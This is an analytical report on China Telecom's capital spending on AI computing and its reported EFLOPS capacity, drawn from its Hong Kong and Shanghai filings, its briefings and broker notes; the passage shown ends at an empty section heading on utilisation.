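# China Telecom's capital spending on AI computing and its reported computing capacity

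## Where the figures come from and what the terms mean

China Telecom Corporation Limited is one of China's three main state-owned carriers, with China Mobile and China Unicom. It ended 2025 with 439 million mobile and 201 million broadband subscribers. Its shares trade in Hong Kong as H shares (code 728) and, since 2021, in Shanghai as A shares (code 601728). The state controls it through a parent, China Telecommunications Corporation, which held 63.90% of the shares in mid-2025. Four more state-owned companies among the ten largest shareholders together held another 9.6%, according to the half-year summary, *中国电信股份有限公司2025年半年度报告摘要* (2025). The cloud arm, Tianyi Cloud, called "China Telecom Cloud" in English filings, took in RMB120.7 billion in 2025. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* cites the market researcher IDC in ranking it second in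 China for public-cloud infrastructure, which means renting out servers and storage.

Since 2023, China Telecom has been cutting its capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as networks, buildings and servers, while putting a growing share of it into computing. In its 2025 results, the company reported 46 EFLOPS of its own AI computing capacity, or 91 EFLOPS including other owners' machines connected to its scheduling platform, Xirang. These figures are all public, but they appear in different documents and in two languages, and some have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

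### Intelligent computing, EFLOPS and number formats

"Intelligent computing" (智算) is the Chinese industry's term for computing on AI accelerator chips rather than general-purpose processors. Accelerators do many simple multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. The usual measure of computing capacity is floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A floating-point number is one that a computer stores as a string of digits plus an exponent. One EFLOPS, or exaFLOPS, is 10^18 such operations per second. China Telecom's *Annual Report 2023* gives this definition in its glossary, and the company's *Interim Report 2025* repeats it.

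The definition leaves out the number format, and without it a reader cannot tell how many chips a capacity figure represents. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and FP16 in 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so the same chip processes more of them per second, with a loss of precision that is acceptable for much AI work. Nvidia rates its A100 accelerator at 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32 and at 312 trillion, sixteen times as many, in FP16 on the chip's dedicated matrix units. One EFLOPS of A100s is therefore about 3,200 chips if the figure is in FP16 and about 51,000 if it is in FP32.

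China Telecom does not state the number format for its 46 and 91 EFLOPS figures. The Shanghai annual report, China Telecom's *中国电信股份有限公司 2025 年年度报告* (2026), states a format for one EFLOPS figure, which comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry reports that the three carriers together could schedule 94.4 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, in FP16, at the end of 2025. China Telecom probably uses FP16 too, since the ministry uses it for the same carriers, but this is a guess, so anyone quoting the company's figures should label them "format not stated".

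Even when the number format is known, EFLOPS normally measures peak speed, which is the number of chips multiplied by the maker's rating for each. Real jobs run slower because chips wait for data and for each other.

### Revenue labels that do not add up

Industrial digitalisation is China Telecom's older, wider revenue category for cloud, data-centre, digital-platform and dedicated-line services to businesses and government. It came to RMB147.3 billion in 2025. In the same results, the company reports RMB120.7 billion for Tianyi Cloud and RMB34.5 billion for AIDC (AI data centre), its name for the data-centre business. Together these make RMB155.2 billion, more than the category they seem to belong to, so the product lines must overlap or include revenue from outside it, and their sum is not a reliable total. The closest label to income from AI is "intelligent revenues", which covers AI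 and intelligent computing services sold to customers and came to RMB12.3 billion.

In August 2026 China Telecom changed its headline revenue categories. Its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) splits revenue from principal businesses into a "Communications Business" and an "Intelligence Business". The Intelligence Business brought in RMB31.1 billion in the half-year, against RMB74.9 billion for industrial digitalisation a year earlier. The lower figure reflects a narrower definition, and on the company's own comparison the Intelligence Business grew 7.1%. Tianyi Cloud's revenue for the same six months was RMB61.8 billion, about twice that of the Intelligence Business, so a good part of what the company counts as cloud revenue must be reported under the Communications Business.

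### Filings, slides and the briefing

China Telecom gives its figures in the results announcement and annual report that stock-exchange rules require, in the slides that management presents with the results, and in what executives tell analysts and reporters at the briefing. Press reports mostly draw on the briefing.

The 2025 figures are spread across these layers. On 24 March 2026 the board approved the accounts and the company issued its results announcement in Hong Kong. The financial review in that announcement gives capex of RMB80,364 million, down 14.1% from 2024, with no breakdown and no forecast for 2026. Someone who reads only the English announcement will conclude that China Telecom disclosed the computing share, 25% of the total, only at the briefing.

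In its Shanghai annual report, under the heading "major non-equity investments" (重大的非股权投资), China Telecom divides its RMB80.4 billion of capital spending into RMB20.2 billion for computing infrastructure (25.1% of the total), RMB40.7 billion for networks, and RMB19.5 billion for integrated information services and supporting facilities. The company also posted this report on the Hong Kong exchange's website as an "overseas regulatory announcement", but only in Chinese, which may be why readers of the English documents miss the breakdown. The company does not define "computing infrastructure" there, so the figure may include data-centre buildings and power supply as well as AI servers.

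Chairman Ke Ruiwen gave the 2026 capex forecast at the briefing that Tuesday. Neither the Hong Kong announcement nor the business plan in the Shanghai report includes one. Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) reported the figure as RMB73 billion, a cut of 9.2%. *CHINA TELECOM Guides 9.2% Drop in Capex This Yr*, from the financial news service AASTOCKS, reported that investment in computing infrastructure would rise 26% and reach 35% of the total.

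Such forecasts are called guidance. They are the least firm of the company's own figures, because management can spend more or less than it planned without having misstated anything. China Telecom warns in both March filings that its forward-looking statements are not a commitment to investors and that it does not intend to update them.

Press reports of guidance can be checked against the filings. Thirty-five per cent of RMB73 billion is RMB25.6 billion. If that is 26% more than the year before, the 2025 figure was about RMB20.3 billion. The Shanghai report gives RMB20.2 billion, and the difference is due to rounding. AASTOCKS's percentages and the filing therefore very likely refer to the same category of spending, which matters when combining them in one series.

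The slides are about as reliable as the briefing. They are management's own summary, useful for their charts and as a written version of what the chairman said there, but if a slide and a filing differ, the filing should take precedence. Analysts' estimates are not part of any of the three layers, even when a broker prints them in the same table as reported figures.

### What the auditors checked

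KPMG audited the 2025 accounts under international accounting standards for Hong Kong and Chinese standards for Shanghai, and gave a clean opinion on both, according to the papers for the annual shareholders' meeting (China Telecom's *中国电信股份有限公司 2025 年年度股东会会议资料* (2026)). KPMG also matched the consolidated results in the Hong Kong announcement to the audited accounts. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the 2023 accounts, so a series that goes back to that year spans a change of auditor.

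An audit opinion covers the financial statements and their notes. Under international auditing standards, the auditor also reads the chairman's statement and management's discussion of the business in an annual report to check for material conflicts with the financial statements, but gives no assurance on them.

Every EFLOPS figure in these documents is in that unaudited part, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures in print. The figures of 46 and 91 EFLOPS appear in the chairman's statement of the Hong Kong announcement and in management's discussion in the Shanghai report. The financial statements in the announcement have no line for computing capacity, and accounting standards do not require one.

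The capex figures are only partly supported by audited accounts. The total of RMB80,364 million and the Shanghai breakdown both appear in the financial review, which is written by management. The audited statements do include property, construction in progress and depreciation, and a badly wrong capex total would be hard to reconcile with them. The split between computing, networks and other spending cannot be checked this way, because the balance sheet does not sort assets into those categories. "Net cash used in investing activities", which was RMB100,288 million in 2025, is not the same as capex because it includes money put into financial products.

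Half-year figures are even weaker evidence. China Telecom marks its 2025 interim accounts as unaudited, though the interim report includes an auditor's review, which is less thorough than an audit. The 2026 interim results, also unaudited, give capex as a single total of RMB32.4 billion. The chairman's statement again gives the capacity figures, which are 70.8 EFLOPS of "proprietary" computing (the new term for self-owned) and 118.8 EFLOPS in total.

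### Finding each number

The quickest way to find the figures is to search the Hong Kong results announcement and the Shanghai annual report for the terms below. For 2025, the company published the Shanghai report on 25 March 2026 but did not publish the full Hong Kong annual report until 27 April.

| Figure | Where to look | Search for | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and profit | Hong Kong announcement, consolidated statements | "Operating revenues" | Audited accounts |
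| Total capex | Hong Kong announcement, financial review | "Capital expenditure" | Management, in a filing |
| Computing-power capex | Shanghai annual report, 重大的非股权投资 | 算力基础设施 | Management, in a filing |
| Guidance for the next year | Results briefing, through Caixin or AASTOCKS; then the slides | "capex" with the chairman's name | Management, at the briefing |
| EFLOPS | Chairman's statement; 管理层讨论与分析 in Shanghai | "EFLOPS" | Management, in a filing |

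EFLOPS figures are best quoted with the whole sentence, because the words just before the number ("self-owned", "self-owned and accessed", "proprietary") determine what it counts, and the date may not be the end of the financial year. The company gives the 91 EFLOPS figure "as of now" in a document dated 24 March 2026, so it refers to March. Searches can also miss material because 天翼 has several English names. It is "Tianyi" in the press, "China Telecom Cloud" for the cloud business in English filings, and "e-Surfing" for many other products.

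### Slips with the unit yi

Chinese expresses large sums in yi (亿), units of 100 million. Dividing by ten converts yi to billions, so the 202 yi of computing investment in the Shanghai report is RMB20.2 billion. Translation software often replaces "yi" with "billion" without changing the digits, which makes the figure ten times too big.

An English version of a Chinese broker's note, published on Futu, an online brokerage with a news service, puts China Telecom's planned 2024 spending on cloud and computing power at "181 billion yuan". The original was presumably 181 yi, or RMB18.1 billion. If capex fell 14.1% to RMB80.4 billion in 2025, the 2024 total was about RMB93.6 billion, roughly half the amount the translation gives for this one category. The same note gives profit forecasts for three successive years of 333.54, 363.56 and 39.209 billion yuan, of which the translation software converted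 only the last correctly. It also gives the company's "total" computing capacity as 4.1 EFLOPS and its intelligent computing capacity as 11.0. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the Chinese word was almost certainly 通用, which means general-purpose.

The original documents also contain errors. The Shanghai report gives the ministry's figure of 94.4 EFLOPS but explains the unit in Chinese as 万亿亿次 operations per second, which is 10^4 × 10^8 × 10^8, or 10^20. The correct expression is 百亿亿次, or 10^18, as in the company's English glossaries. The 94.4 figure is unaffected, but a reader who converts it using the Chinese words will get a result 100 times too high.

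### Two revenue figures for one year

For 2025 China Telecom reported revenue of RMB529,559 million in Hong Kong and RMB523,925 million in Shanghai. Both figures are correct, but they follow different accounting standards and differ by RMB5.6 billion, or about 1%. Profit attributable to shareholders (RMB33,185 million), service revenue and total assets are the same in both sets of accounts, which suggests that the difference is one of presentation. Government grants are probably the cause. The Hong Kong accounts include them in revenue under "sales of goods and others", as a note shows, whereas Chinese practice is usually to report them separately as other income. The company does not publish a reconciliation that would confirm this.

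The one per cent difference between the Hong Kong and Shanghai revenue figures matters because revenue was almost flat in 2025, up 0.0% on the Hong Kong basis and 0.1% on the Shanghai basis. Someone who compares the Shanghai figure for 2024 with the Hong Kong figure for 2025 will wrongly find growth of 1.1%. The opposite mix produces a fall of 1.0%. Brokers' tables make this mistake easy. In a note that covers both share classes, Gao and Tang (2026), analysts at Huatai Securities, use the Shanghai figure for 2025 and forecast RMB519,775 million for 2026, a drop of 0.8%. Compared with the Hong Kong figure, the same forecast would appear to be a drop of 1.8%.

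Capex is RMB80.4 billion on either basis. It is 15.2% of revenue using the Hong Kong figure and 15.3% using the Shanghai figure, so the choice makes little difference to that ratio as long as the basis stays the same from year to year.

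## How to work out the share of capex going to computing

The computing share is computing capex divided by total capex, and both have changed since 2023. China Telecom has cut total capex every year. It has also changed the categories it uses to report capex, so the percentages quoted for 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not all measure the same thing.

### Total capex, guidance and outcome

The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* and *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. Guidance comes from the briefing each March. Amounts are in billions of yuan, and the last column uses revenue on the Hong Kong basis.

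| Year | Guidance | Outcome | Outcome against guidance | Change from the year before | Capex as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 98.8 | – | – | 19.2% |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 93.5 | −2.6% | −5.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | 83.6 | 80.36 | −3.9% | −14.1% | 15.2% |
| 2026 | 73.0 | 32.4 (first half) | – | −9.2% (guided) | – |

If the company spends what it guided for 2026, capex will have fallen 26% in three years.

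China Telecom spent less than it had guided in both years that have a forecast and an outcome, by RMB2.5 billion in 2024 and RMB3.2 billion in 2025. A similar percentage shortfall would put 2026 capex at RMB70–71 billion. But two years are too few to establish a pattern, and spending in the first half of 2026 suggests the company may not undershoot again. Half-year capex fell 5%, from RMB34.2 billion to RMB32.4 billion, while the full-year guidance implies a 9% fall. By the end of June the company had used 44% of its 2026 budget, compared with 41% of its 2025 budget a year earlier. To meet its guidance of RMB73 billion, it would have to spend RMB40.6 billion in the second half, 12% less than in the second half of 2025. If it spreads its spending over the year as it did in 2025, the total will be about RMB76 billion.

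China Telecom gives no full-year capex figure in its August 2026 interim announcement, so the RMB73 billion is best labelled "March 2026 guidance". A revision might appear in the August briefing or the third-quarter results.

Brokers' tables are a poor substitute for the company's own capex totals. *深入实施“云改数转智惠”战略，以 Token 经营为主线* (王, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a note from the Chinese broker TF Securities, includes a cash-flow line for capital expenditure (资本支出) that runs from RMB96.9 billion in 2024 to 83.2 billion in 2025, 11.6 billion in 2026 and 100.2 billion in 2027. The first two values are probably cash payments, whose timing differs somewhat from that of the spending the company counts as capex. The 2026 value looks like a residual from the spreadsheet's other assumptions, since an 86% cut is implausible. The note also repeats the company's own split of 2025 capex, so it does not independently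 confirm that split.

### How the categories changed

In March 2024 management planned about RMB37 billion of capex for industrial digitalisation that year, including about RMB18 billion for cloud and computing. (The second figure is the one that translation software turned into "181 billion yuan" in the broker's note on Futu.)

China Telecom's *2024 年年度报告*, its Shanghai annual report for 2024, puts actual spending at RMB32.5 billion for the wider category and RMB29.9 billion for the mobile network. That passage does not label the remaining RMB31.1 billion, and there is no line for computing.

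In 2024, China Telecom spent 12% less than planned on industrial digitalisation, the category that was supposed to take a growing share of capex. Total capex was only 2.6% under plan, and spending on everything else was about RMB2 billion over (RMB61 billion against RMB59 billion). In its account of the year's investment, the company does not explain why it underspent on industrial digitalisation.

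Management's guidance for 2025 was a 22% increase in computing investment. The Shanghai report for that year then replaced both 2024 headings with three new ones: computing infrastructure, network infrastructure, and integrated information services with supporting facilities. The 2026 guidance uses the new headings.

| Year | Category | RMB billion | Share of total capex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
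| 2024 | Industrial digitalisation | about 37 | 39% | Guidance |
| 2024 | Cloud and computing, within the above | about 18 | 19% | Guidance |
| 2024 | Industrial digitalisation | 32.5 | 34.8% | Filing |
| 2025 | Computing infrastructure | 20.2 | 25.1% | Filing |
| 2026 | Computing infrastructure | about 25.6 | 35% | Guidance |

The latest "digital" or "computing" shares are 35% for 2024, 25% for 2025 and 35% for 2026, but the 2024 figure covers a much wider category than the other two. Charting them as one series would show a sharp fall in 2025 and a recovery in 2026, neither of which happened.

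Comparing the network figures carries the same risk in the other direction. Mobile network capex was RMB29.9 billion in 2024 and network infrastructure capex was RMB40.7 billion in 2025, which looks like a 36% rise in a year when total capex fell by 14%. More likely, the new heading includes fixed-line and backbone networks, which were part of the unlabelled remainder in the 2024 report.

Some computing infrastructure may also have fallen outside the old category, industrial digitalisation. For example, a server that stores household customers' photographs may not have been counted there. China Telecom has not published figures that link the two sets of headings, such as 2024 spending restated under the 2025 headings. Anyone who wants a series that starts before 2025 therefore has to make an assumption and state it.

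### An estimate for 2024

Three assumptions are reasonable, and they give noticeably different answers.

If the company spent all of the RMB18 billion it had planned for cloud and computing in 2024, computing made up 19% of that year's capex, and the RMB20.2 billion spent in 2025 was a rise of only 12%.

China Telecom may instead have underspent on cloud and computing by 12%, as it did on industrial digitalisation overall. Its cloud and computing spending would then be RMB15.8 billion for 2024, or 17% of capex, and would grow by 28% in 2025.

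The third method is to work backwards from the guidance. If computing investment rose by 22% in 2025, as guided, the 2024 base was RMB16.6 billion, or 18% of capex. This is the weakest of the three methods because it assumes that management hit its computing target exactly, in a year when total capex missed its target by almost 4%.

All three also assume that "cloud and computing" in the 2024 plan means roughly the same as "computing infrastructure" in the 2025 report. If so, computing took between 17% and 19% of capex in 2024 and 25% in 2025. The share rose under any of the assumptions, but the growth rate is uncertain, so these figures can't show whether China Telecom met its 22% target. It did so only if it spent RMB16.6 billion or less on computing in 2024.

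For most purposes it is better to start the series in 2025 and show 2024 separately as an estimate.

### From 25% to 35%

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is more reliable because both figures appear to use the same category. Allowing for rounding in the percentages in China Telecom's guidance, its planned computing spending for 2026 is about RMB25.3 billion to RMB25.6 billion, compared with the RMB20.2 billion it reports for 2025.

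The share rises by ten percentage points, but computing spending does not account for all of it. Had total capex stayed at RMB80.4 billion, spending RMB25.6 billion on computing would have made the share 32%. About seven of the ten points therefore come from more money for computing, and about three come from the smaller total. (The split depends a little on the order of the steps. Shrinking the total first, with computing held at RMB20.2 billion, takes the share to 27.7%, so the smaller total then explains two and a half points.)

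According to accounts of the same briefing, management's guidance for networks is a 26% cut, to 41% of total capex. This figure does not appear in any filing, but it passes the same test as the computing guidance because the share and the cut give similar amounts in yuan: 41% of RMB73 billion is RMB29.9 billion, and RMB40.7 billion less 26% is RMB30.1 billion. Networks and computing together leave 24% of the total, or RMB17.5 billion, for information services and supporting facilities.

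| RMB billion | 2025 outcome | 2026 guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 20.2 | 25.6 | +5.4 |
| Network infrastructure | 40.7 | 29.9 | −10.8 |
| Information services and supporting facilities | 19.5 | 17.5 | −2.0 |
| Total | 80.4 | 73.0 | −7.4 |

Headlines about a "shift" to AI are right about the direction of China Telecom's spending, but the planned increase for computing is about half the planned cut to networks. The company does not plan to spend the other half of the money cut from networks.

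The 35% share will also change if actual spending differs from guidance. If total capex again comes in about 3% under guidance, at RMB70.6 billion, and computing spending stays as planned, the share rises to 36%. If the whole shortfall comes out of computing, the share falls to 33%, and computing spending grows by about 14% instead of 26%. The second case is worth taking seriously, given what happened to industrial digitalisation in 2024.

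China Telecom's computing capex is not a budget for AI chips, and it may also cover buildings and power supply. AASTOCKS (2026) reported that chairman Ke Ruiwen included the construction of AI data centres when he spoke of building computing infrastructure in the coming five-year plan, which makes this more likely. Capex also excludes shareholdings. In 2025, China Telecom subsidiaries invested RMB172 million in shares of Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese makers of AI chips. The company counts this as financial investment, and the amount is less than 1% of the computing figure.

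### Management's reasons for the shift

The easiest reason to check is that the heaviest part of 5G construction is over. China Telecom reported continuous 5G coverage down to township level nationwide by the end of 2024. It shares the construction and cost of its 5G network with China Unicom. In its account of 2025 investment, it describes network spending as targeted at particular areas and uses.

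5G construction has not stopped. The number of 5G base stations in the middle and high frequency bands rose from 1.375 million at the end of 2024 to more than 1.54 million at the end of 2025, and passed 1.65 million by mid-2026. China Telecom shares this network, so it did not pay for all of these stations. Even so, the increase is large enough that it is more accurate to say only the heavy phase of 5G construction has ended.

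The second reason is that management expects growth from AI data centres, which Ke said at the March 2026 briefing would be the major source of future revenue and profit, according to AASTOCKS. He pointed to more than 20 high-power projects with a combined 1.2 gigawatts, compared with rack capacity of just over 3.2 gigawatts at the end of 2025. AASTOCKS puts the contract amounts at more than RMB100 million. That is far too small to be the total for 1.2 gigawatts, so it is either a minimum for each project or another error in converting the Chinese unit yi (100 million).

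Slow growth in the older businesses gives management a motive to look elsewhere. In 2025 mobile service revenue grew by 1.0%, and fixed-line and smart-home revenue by 0.2%. But the data-centre business does not yet fit Ke's description. Its 2025 revenue was RMB34.5 billion, or 7% of service revenue. In 2024, when the company still called the business IDC (internet data centre), revenue was RMB33.0 billion, so growth was about 4.5% if the new label covers the same things. Growth was higher in the first half of 2026, at 9.3%. Revenue from intelligent computing rose by 95% in the same period, but China Telecom does not give the amount.

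State planning matters too. China's 15th Five-Year Plan began in 2026, and the company's interim announcement cites national plans for "Six Networks", one of them for computing power. AASTOCKS reports Ke as saying that the company will "moderately advance" computing construction. This probably translates 适度超前, a phrase in the last two Shanghai annual reports that means building somewhat ahead of demand, rather than at a modest pace. A company that builds ahead of demand accepts that some capacity may stand idle for a time, so the spending plan alone is not evidence that customers have already ordered the computing.

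According to press reports, management also said in March 2025 that computing investment had no fixed ceiling. This remark is unconfirmed and deserves less weight than the other reasons. It does not appear in the investment section or the business plan of the Shanghai report published that month. The primary source would be a recording or transcript of the briefing on 25 March 2025. GuruFocus' *Full Year 2024 China Telecom Corp Ltd Earnings Call (Chinese, English) Transcript* (2025) lists four executives on the platform, including Ke, and its English text comes from a simultaneous interpreter. It would be best to confirm the speaker's name and the Chinese wording before quoting the remark. On the estimates above, computing investment grew by between 12% and 28% in 2025, against guidance of 22%, which does not suggest that the company abandoned its budget.

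Cash is another motive, although management does not list it among the reasons for the shift. China Telecom promised in 2024 to raise its dividend to more than 75% of profit within three years, and it proposed 75% for 2025, or about RMB24.9 billion. In the Shanghai accounts, cash from operations fell by RMB20.7 billion in 2025. The company blames slow payment by business customers and its own prompt payment of suppliers. The RMB13.1 billion cut in capex offset almost two-thirds of the fall.

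Free cash flow fell in 2025 on a like-for-like basis, but the published figures show it roughly doubling, from RMB22.2 billion in 2024 to RMB44.7 billion, because the company changed the formula. The 2024 figure is EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) minus capex, income tax and most depreciation on leased assets. The 2025 figure is cash from operations minus capex. The newer formula gives about RMB51.8 billion when applied to the 2024 Shanghai accounts. If capex had stayed at its 2024 level, 2025 free cash flow would have been about RMB31 billion, not far above the dividend.

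## How to read and test the reported computing capacity

The computing capacity that China Telecom owns grows at a different rate from the larger total that includes other owners' machines. Only the owned capacity can sensibly be compared with the company's capital spending.

### The two series

All amounts are in EFLOPS.

| Date | Self-owned | Added since the previous date | Self-owned plus accessed | Accessed, by subtraction |
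|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 11 | – | – | – |
| Mid-2024 | 21 | 10 | 43 | 22 |
| End of 2024 | 35 | 14 | 62 | 27 |
| Mid-2025 | 43 | 8 | 77 | 34 |
| End of 2025 | 46 | 3 | 91 (March 2026) | at most 45 |
| Mid-2026 | 70.8 | 24.8 | over 118.8 | over 48 |

The first self-owned figure comes from China Telecom's *Sustainability Report 2023*. The company added 8.1 EFLOPS in 2023, so it had 2.9 EFLOPS at the end of 2022. The mid-2024 row comes from the slides in China Telecom's *2024 Interim Results* (2024), and the mid-2025 row comes from its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). The other rows come from the results announcements for their periods. Readers who want a mid-2023 figure can look in China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). That figure should lie between 2.9 and 11 EFLOPS.

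The combined series is the rougher of the two. For mid-2024 the company reported only the parts, so the total of 43 EFLOPS is their sum. For mid-2025 it dropped the word "intelligent" and described the 77 EFLOPS as computing power, in a sentence that also mentions general-purpose computing and supercomputing. Some of the 34 EFLOPS of accessed capacity may therefore not be AI computing.

Subtracting the 46 EFLOPS China Telecom owned at the end of 2025 from the 91 EFLOPS total for March 2026 probably overstates accessed capacity. By late March, the company had probably installed some of the 24.8 EFLOPS it added in the first half of 2026. If it added capacity at an even pace, it owned about 57 EFLOPS by then and had access to about 34 more.

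### How mixing the series exaggerates growth

Comparing an earlier figure for self-owned capacity with a later combined figure greatly overstates growth. Going from 35 EFLOPS (self-owned) at the end of 2024 to 91 (combined) in March 2026 gives a rise of 160%, but self-owned capacity rose by 31% over 2025 and the combined figure by 47%. The same mistake with the latest numbers, from 46 to 118.8 EFLOPS, gives 158%, while the correct increases are 54% for self-owned capacity and 31% for the combined total.

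China Telecom describes its 91 EFLOPS figure inconsistently. Its *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report* lists 46 EFLOPS of self-owned capacity and 91 EFLOPS of "accessed computing power", which, read literally, would add up to 137. In its results announcement for the same year, the company describes the 91 EFLOPS as self-owned and accessed capacity together, which also fits the totals reported before and after.

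### How Xirang connects other owners' machines

Scheduling platforms such as Xirang all work in roughly the same way. A partner links its cluster to the platform, which tracks the chips there and how busy they are. When a customer submits a job, the scheduler picks a site with suitable chips and network links, the data goes there, and the job runs on the partner's machines.

In its 2024 slides, China Telecom lists a computing "gateway" and "plug-in" for this purpose, along with topology-aware scheduling, which takes account of how the chips are wired together. The parts of a training job exchange data constantly and slow down when the links between them are poor. Xirang 2.0, the version in the August 2026 results, supports more than 20 types of chip. This range matters in China, where a program written for one maker's accelerator often needs rewriting for another's.

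The number of partners rose from 39 in mid-2024 to 50 at the end of that year. China Telecom does not disclose how much capacity these partners have reserved for its customers. It also does not disclose whether they have connected the same machines to another carrier's platform, in which case both carriers could count them. Some accessed capacity may belong to customers who use Xirang mainly to manage their own machines, a use China Telecom mentions in its 2026 interim results.

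### Which number format, and how many chips

China Telecom leaves out the number format throughout both series, including in the glossary of China Telecom's *Interim Report 2024* (2024) and in a footnote to the 62 EFLOPS figure in the 2024 results. The 70.8 EFLOPS figure has no definition attached. (China Mobile's capacity, by contrast, carries an FP16 label in Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*.)

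China Telecom's 2023 sustainability report suggests that the company measures computing capacity in FP16. It describes a vehicle-mounted data centre, built with Huawei and other partners, in which 64 accelerators supply about 20 PFLOPS (0.02 EFLOPS), or about 312 trillion operations per second each. The company does not name the chip, though it says the vehicle supports computing services based on Ascend, Huawei's AI chip line. No accelerator on sale in 2023 reached 312 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32, so the figure is almost certainly 16-bit. China Telecom probably rates the rest of its computing capacity the same way, but one vehicle is weak evidence for this.

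By coincidence, 312 trillion is also Nvidia's FP16 rating for the A100. At that rate, 70.8 EFLOPS equals about 227,000 A100s.

If the reported capacity were measured in FP32, it would equal 3.6 million A100s, which is not believable. The 24.8 EFLOPS added in the first half of 2026 would alone equal 1.3 million A100s. If the company spent about RMB11 billion on computing in that half, each A100 would have cost less than RMB9,000, including its share of the server and the building.

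The 227,000 figure expresses capacity in A100 equivalents and is not a count of actual chips. It assumes FP16 and Nvidia's peak "dense" rating. Nvidia also lists twice that speed for models in which half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, and using that rating would halve the figure. The figure doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which can matter as much as peak speed. The real fleet is a mixture that includes Chinese accelerators, and each chip faster than an A100 reduces the number of chips needed for the same capacity.

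### Capacity against spending

Dividing computing capex by the self-owned capacity added in the same period gives a cost per EFLOPS. For 2025, RMB20.2 billion divided by 11 EFLOPS is about RMB1.8 billion per EFLOPS.

China Telecom has not published computing capex for the first half of 2026. AASTOCKS reported guidance that computing would make up 35% of full-year capex. If that share held in the first half, computing capex would be RMB11.3 billion of the RMB32.4 billion total. Dividing that by 24.8 gives RMB0.46 billion per unit, a quarter of the 2025 cost.

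Even if all capex in that half had gone to computing, the cost would have been RMB1.3 billion per EFLOPS, well below the 2025 figure. The 35% assumption therefore does not explain the difference.

In a longer series, 2025 looks as odd as 2026. The table uses the range of estimates for 2024 computing capex and an assumed computing share of 25% of capex in each half of 2025.

| Period | Computing capex, RMB billion | EFLOPS added | RMB billion per EFLOPS |
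|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15.8–18 (estimate) | 24 | 0.66–0.75 |
| First half of 2025 | 8.6 (assumed) | 8 | 1.1 |
| Second half of 2025 | 11.6 (assumed) | 3 | 3.9 |
| First half of 2026 | 11.3 (assumed) | 24.8 | 0.46 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 22.9 (assumed) | 27.8 | 0.82 |

The half-year with the highest cost per EFLOPS comes immediately before the one with the lowest. Together, they average RMB0.82 billion per EFLOPS, close to the 2024 figure. One would expect this if the company paid for a lot of equipment in late 2025 and began counting it as capacity in 2026.

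### What the accounts say about the fall in cost

The balance sheet offers a partial check on that explanation. Construction in progress covers assets not yet ready for use, and right-of-use assets are those the company leases. The first three rows are in billions of yuan.

| | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction in progress | 58.8 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
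| Property, plant and equipment | 427.1 | 405.6 | 416.2 | 393.4 |
| Right-of-use assets | 69.1 | 62.9 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| Self-owned EFLOPS | 35 | 43 | 46 | 70.8 |

Construction in progress rose by RMB13 billion in 2026, but this is weak evidence about whether servers bought in 2025 had been waiting there. If they had, the line should have fallen as they entered service. However, the line also includes base stations, cables and buildings, and it probably follows a yearly cycle in which the company starts projects early in the year and finishes them late in the year. In 2025, it rose by RMB12 billion in the first half, when the company added only 8 EFLOPS, and fell by RMB14 billion in the second half, when the company added 3 EFLOPS.

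Capex minus the rise in construction in progress gives a rough value for the assets finished in each period. It comes to RMB22 billion in the first half of 2025, RMB61 billion in the second half and RMB19 billion in the first half of 2026. So the value of finished assets peaked just before the jump in capacity.

At RMB0.82 billion each, the 24.8 new EFLOPS would have cost RMB20 billion, more than everything the company finished in that half, including networks. If they cost close to the usual amount, the company must already have recorded a good part of them as finished equipment by December. It may count machines as capacity only after testing them or opening them to customers. Of the possible explanations, this kind of delay has the most support in the filings, but they don't list AI servers separately, so they can't confirm it.

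There is less evidence for leasing. China Telecom does not say whether its "proprietary" capacity can include leased machines, though Yicai Global reports that China Mobile's figure does. Long leases would appear in right-of-use assets, which fell by RMB6 billion in the first half of 2026, as they had a year earlier. New leases worth a few billion yuan could still be hidden in that total, because existing leases lose value every month. Leases of a year or less, and contracts to buy computing as a service, would be operating expenses instead. The most likely line for them, network operations and support, fell by RMB1.1 billion from a year earlier. However, just before giving the 24.8 EFLOPS figure, China Telecom mentions working with "industry chain partners" on computing supply, which could include such arrangements.

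Cheaper or faster chips probably explain part of the fall, but a fourfold drop within months would be extraordinary. The company doesn't publish the prices or models of its chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall they explain.

If computing capex includes buildings and power supply, they would raise the cost in every period. They would explain the fall only if construction took a much smaller share of the spending in 2026, but management's plans for AI data centres suggest the opposite.

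A changed definition is the hardest explanation to rule out. The word "proprietary" is weak evidence of a change, because the company had already used it for the 21 EFLOPS in its 2024 slides. The company also presents the 24.8 EFLOPS as an addition to the old total, and 46 plus 24.8 is exactly 70.8. But a change of number format would not show up in the wording or the sum. Chips that support 8-bit numbers typically run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a company that rated its new chips in 8-bit could report 24.8 EFLOPS for machines it would previously have counted as 12.4. At 12.4 EFLOPS, the cost would be RMB0.91 billion per EFLOPS, close to the average over the longer period. The filings contain no evidence of such a switch, but they don't give the number format, so it remains possible.

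For anyone who wants a single cost figure, a period of at least twelve months is much safer than a half-year.

### The 94% utilisation rate

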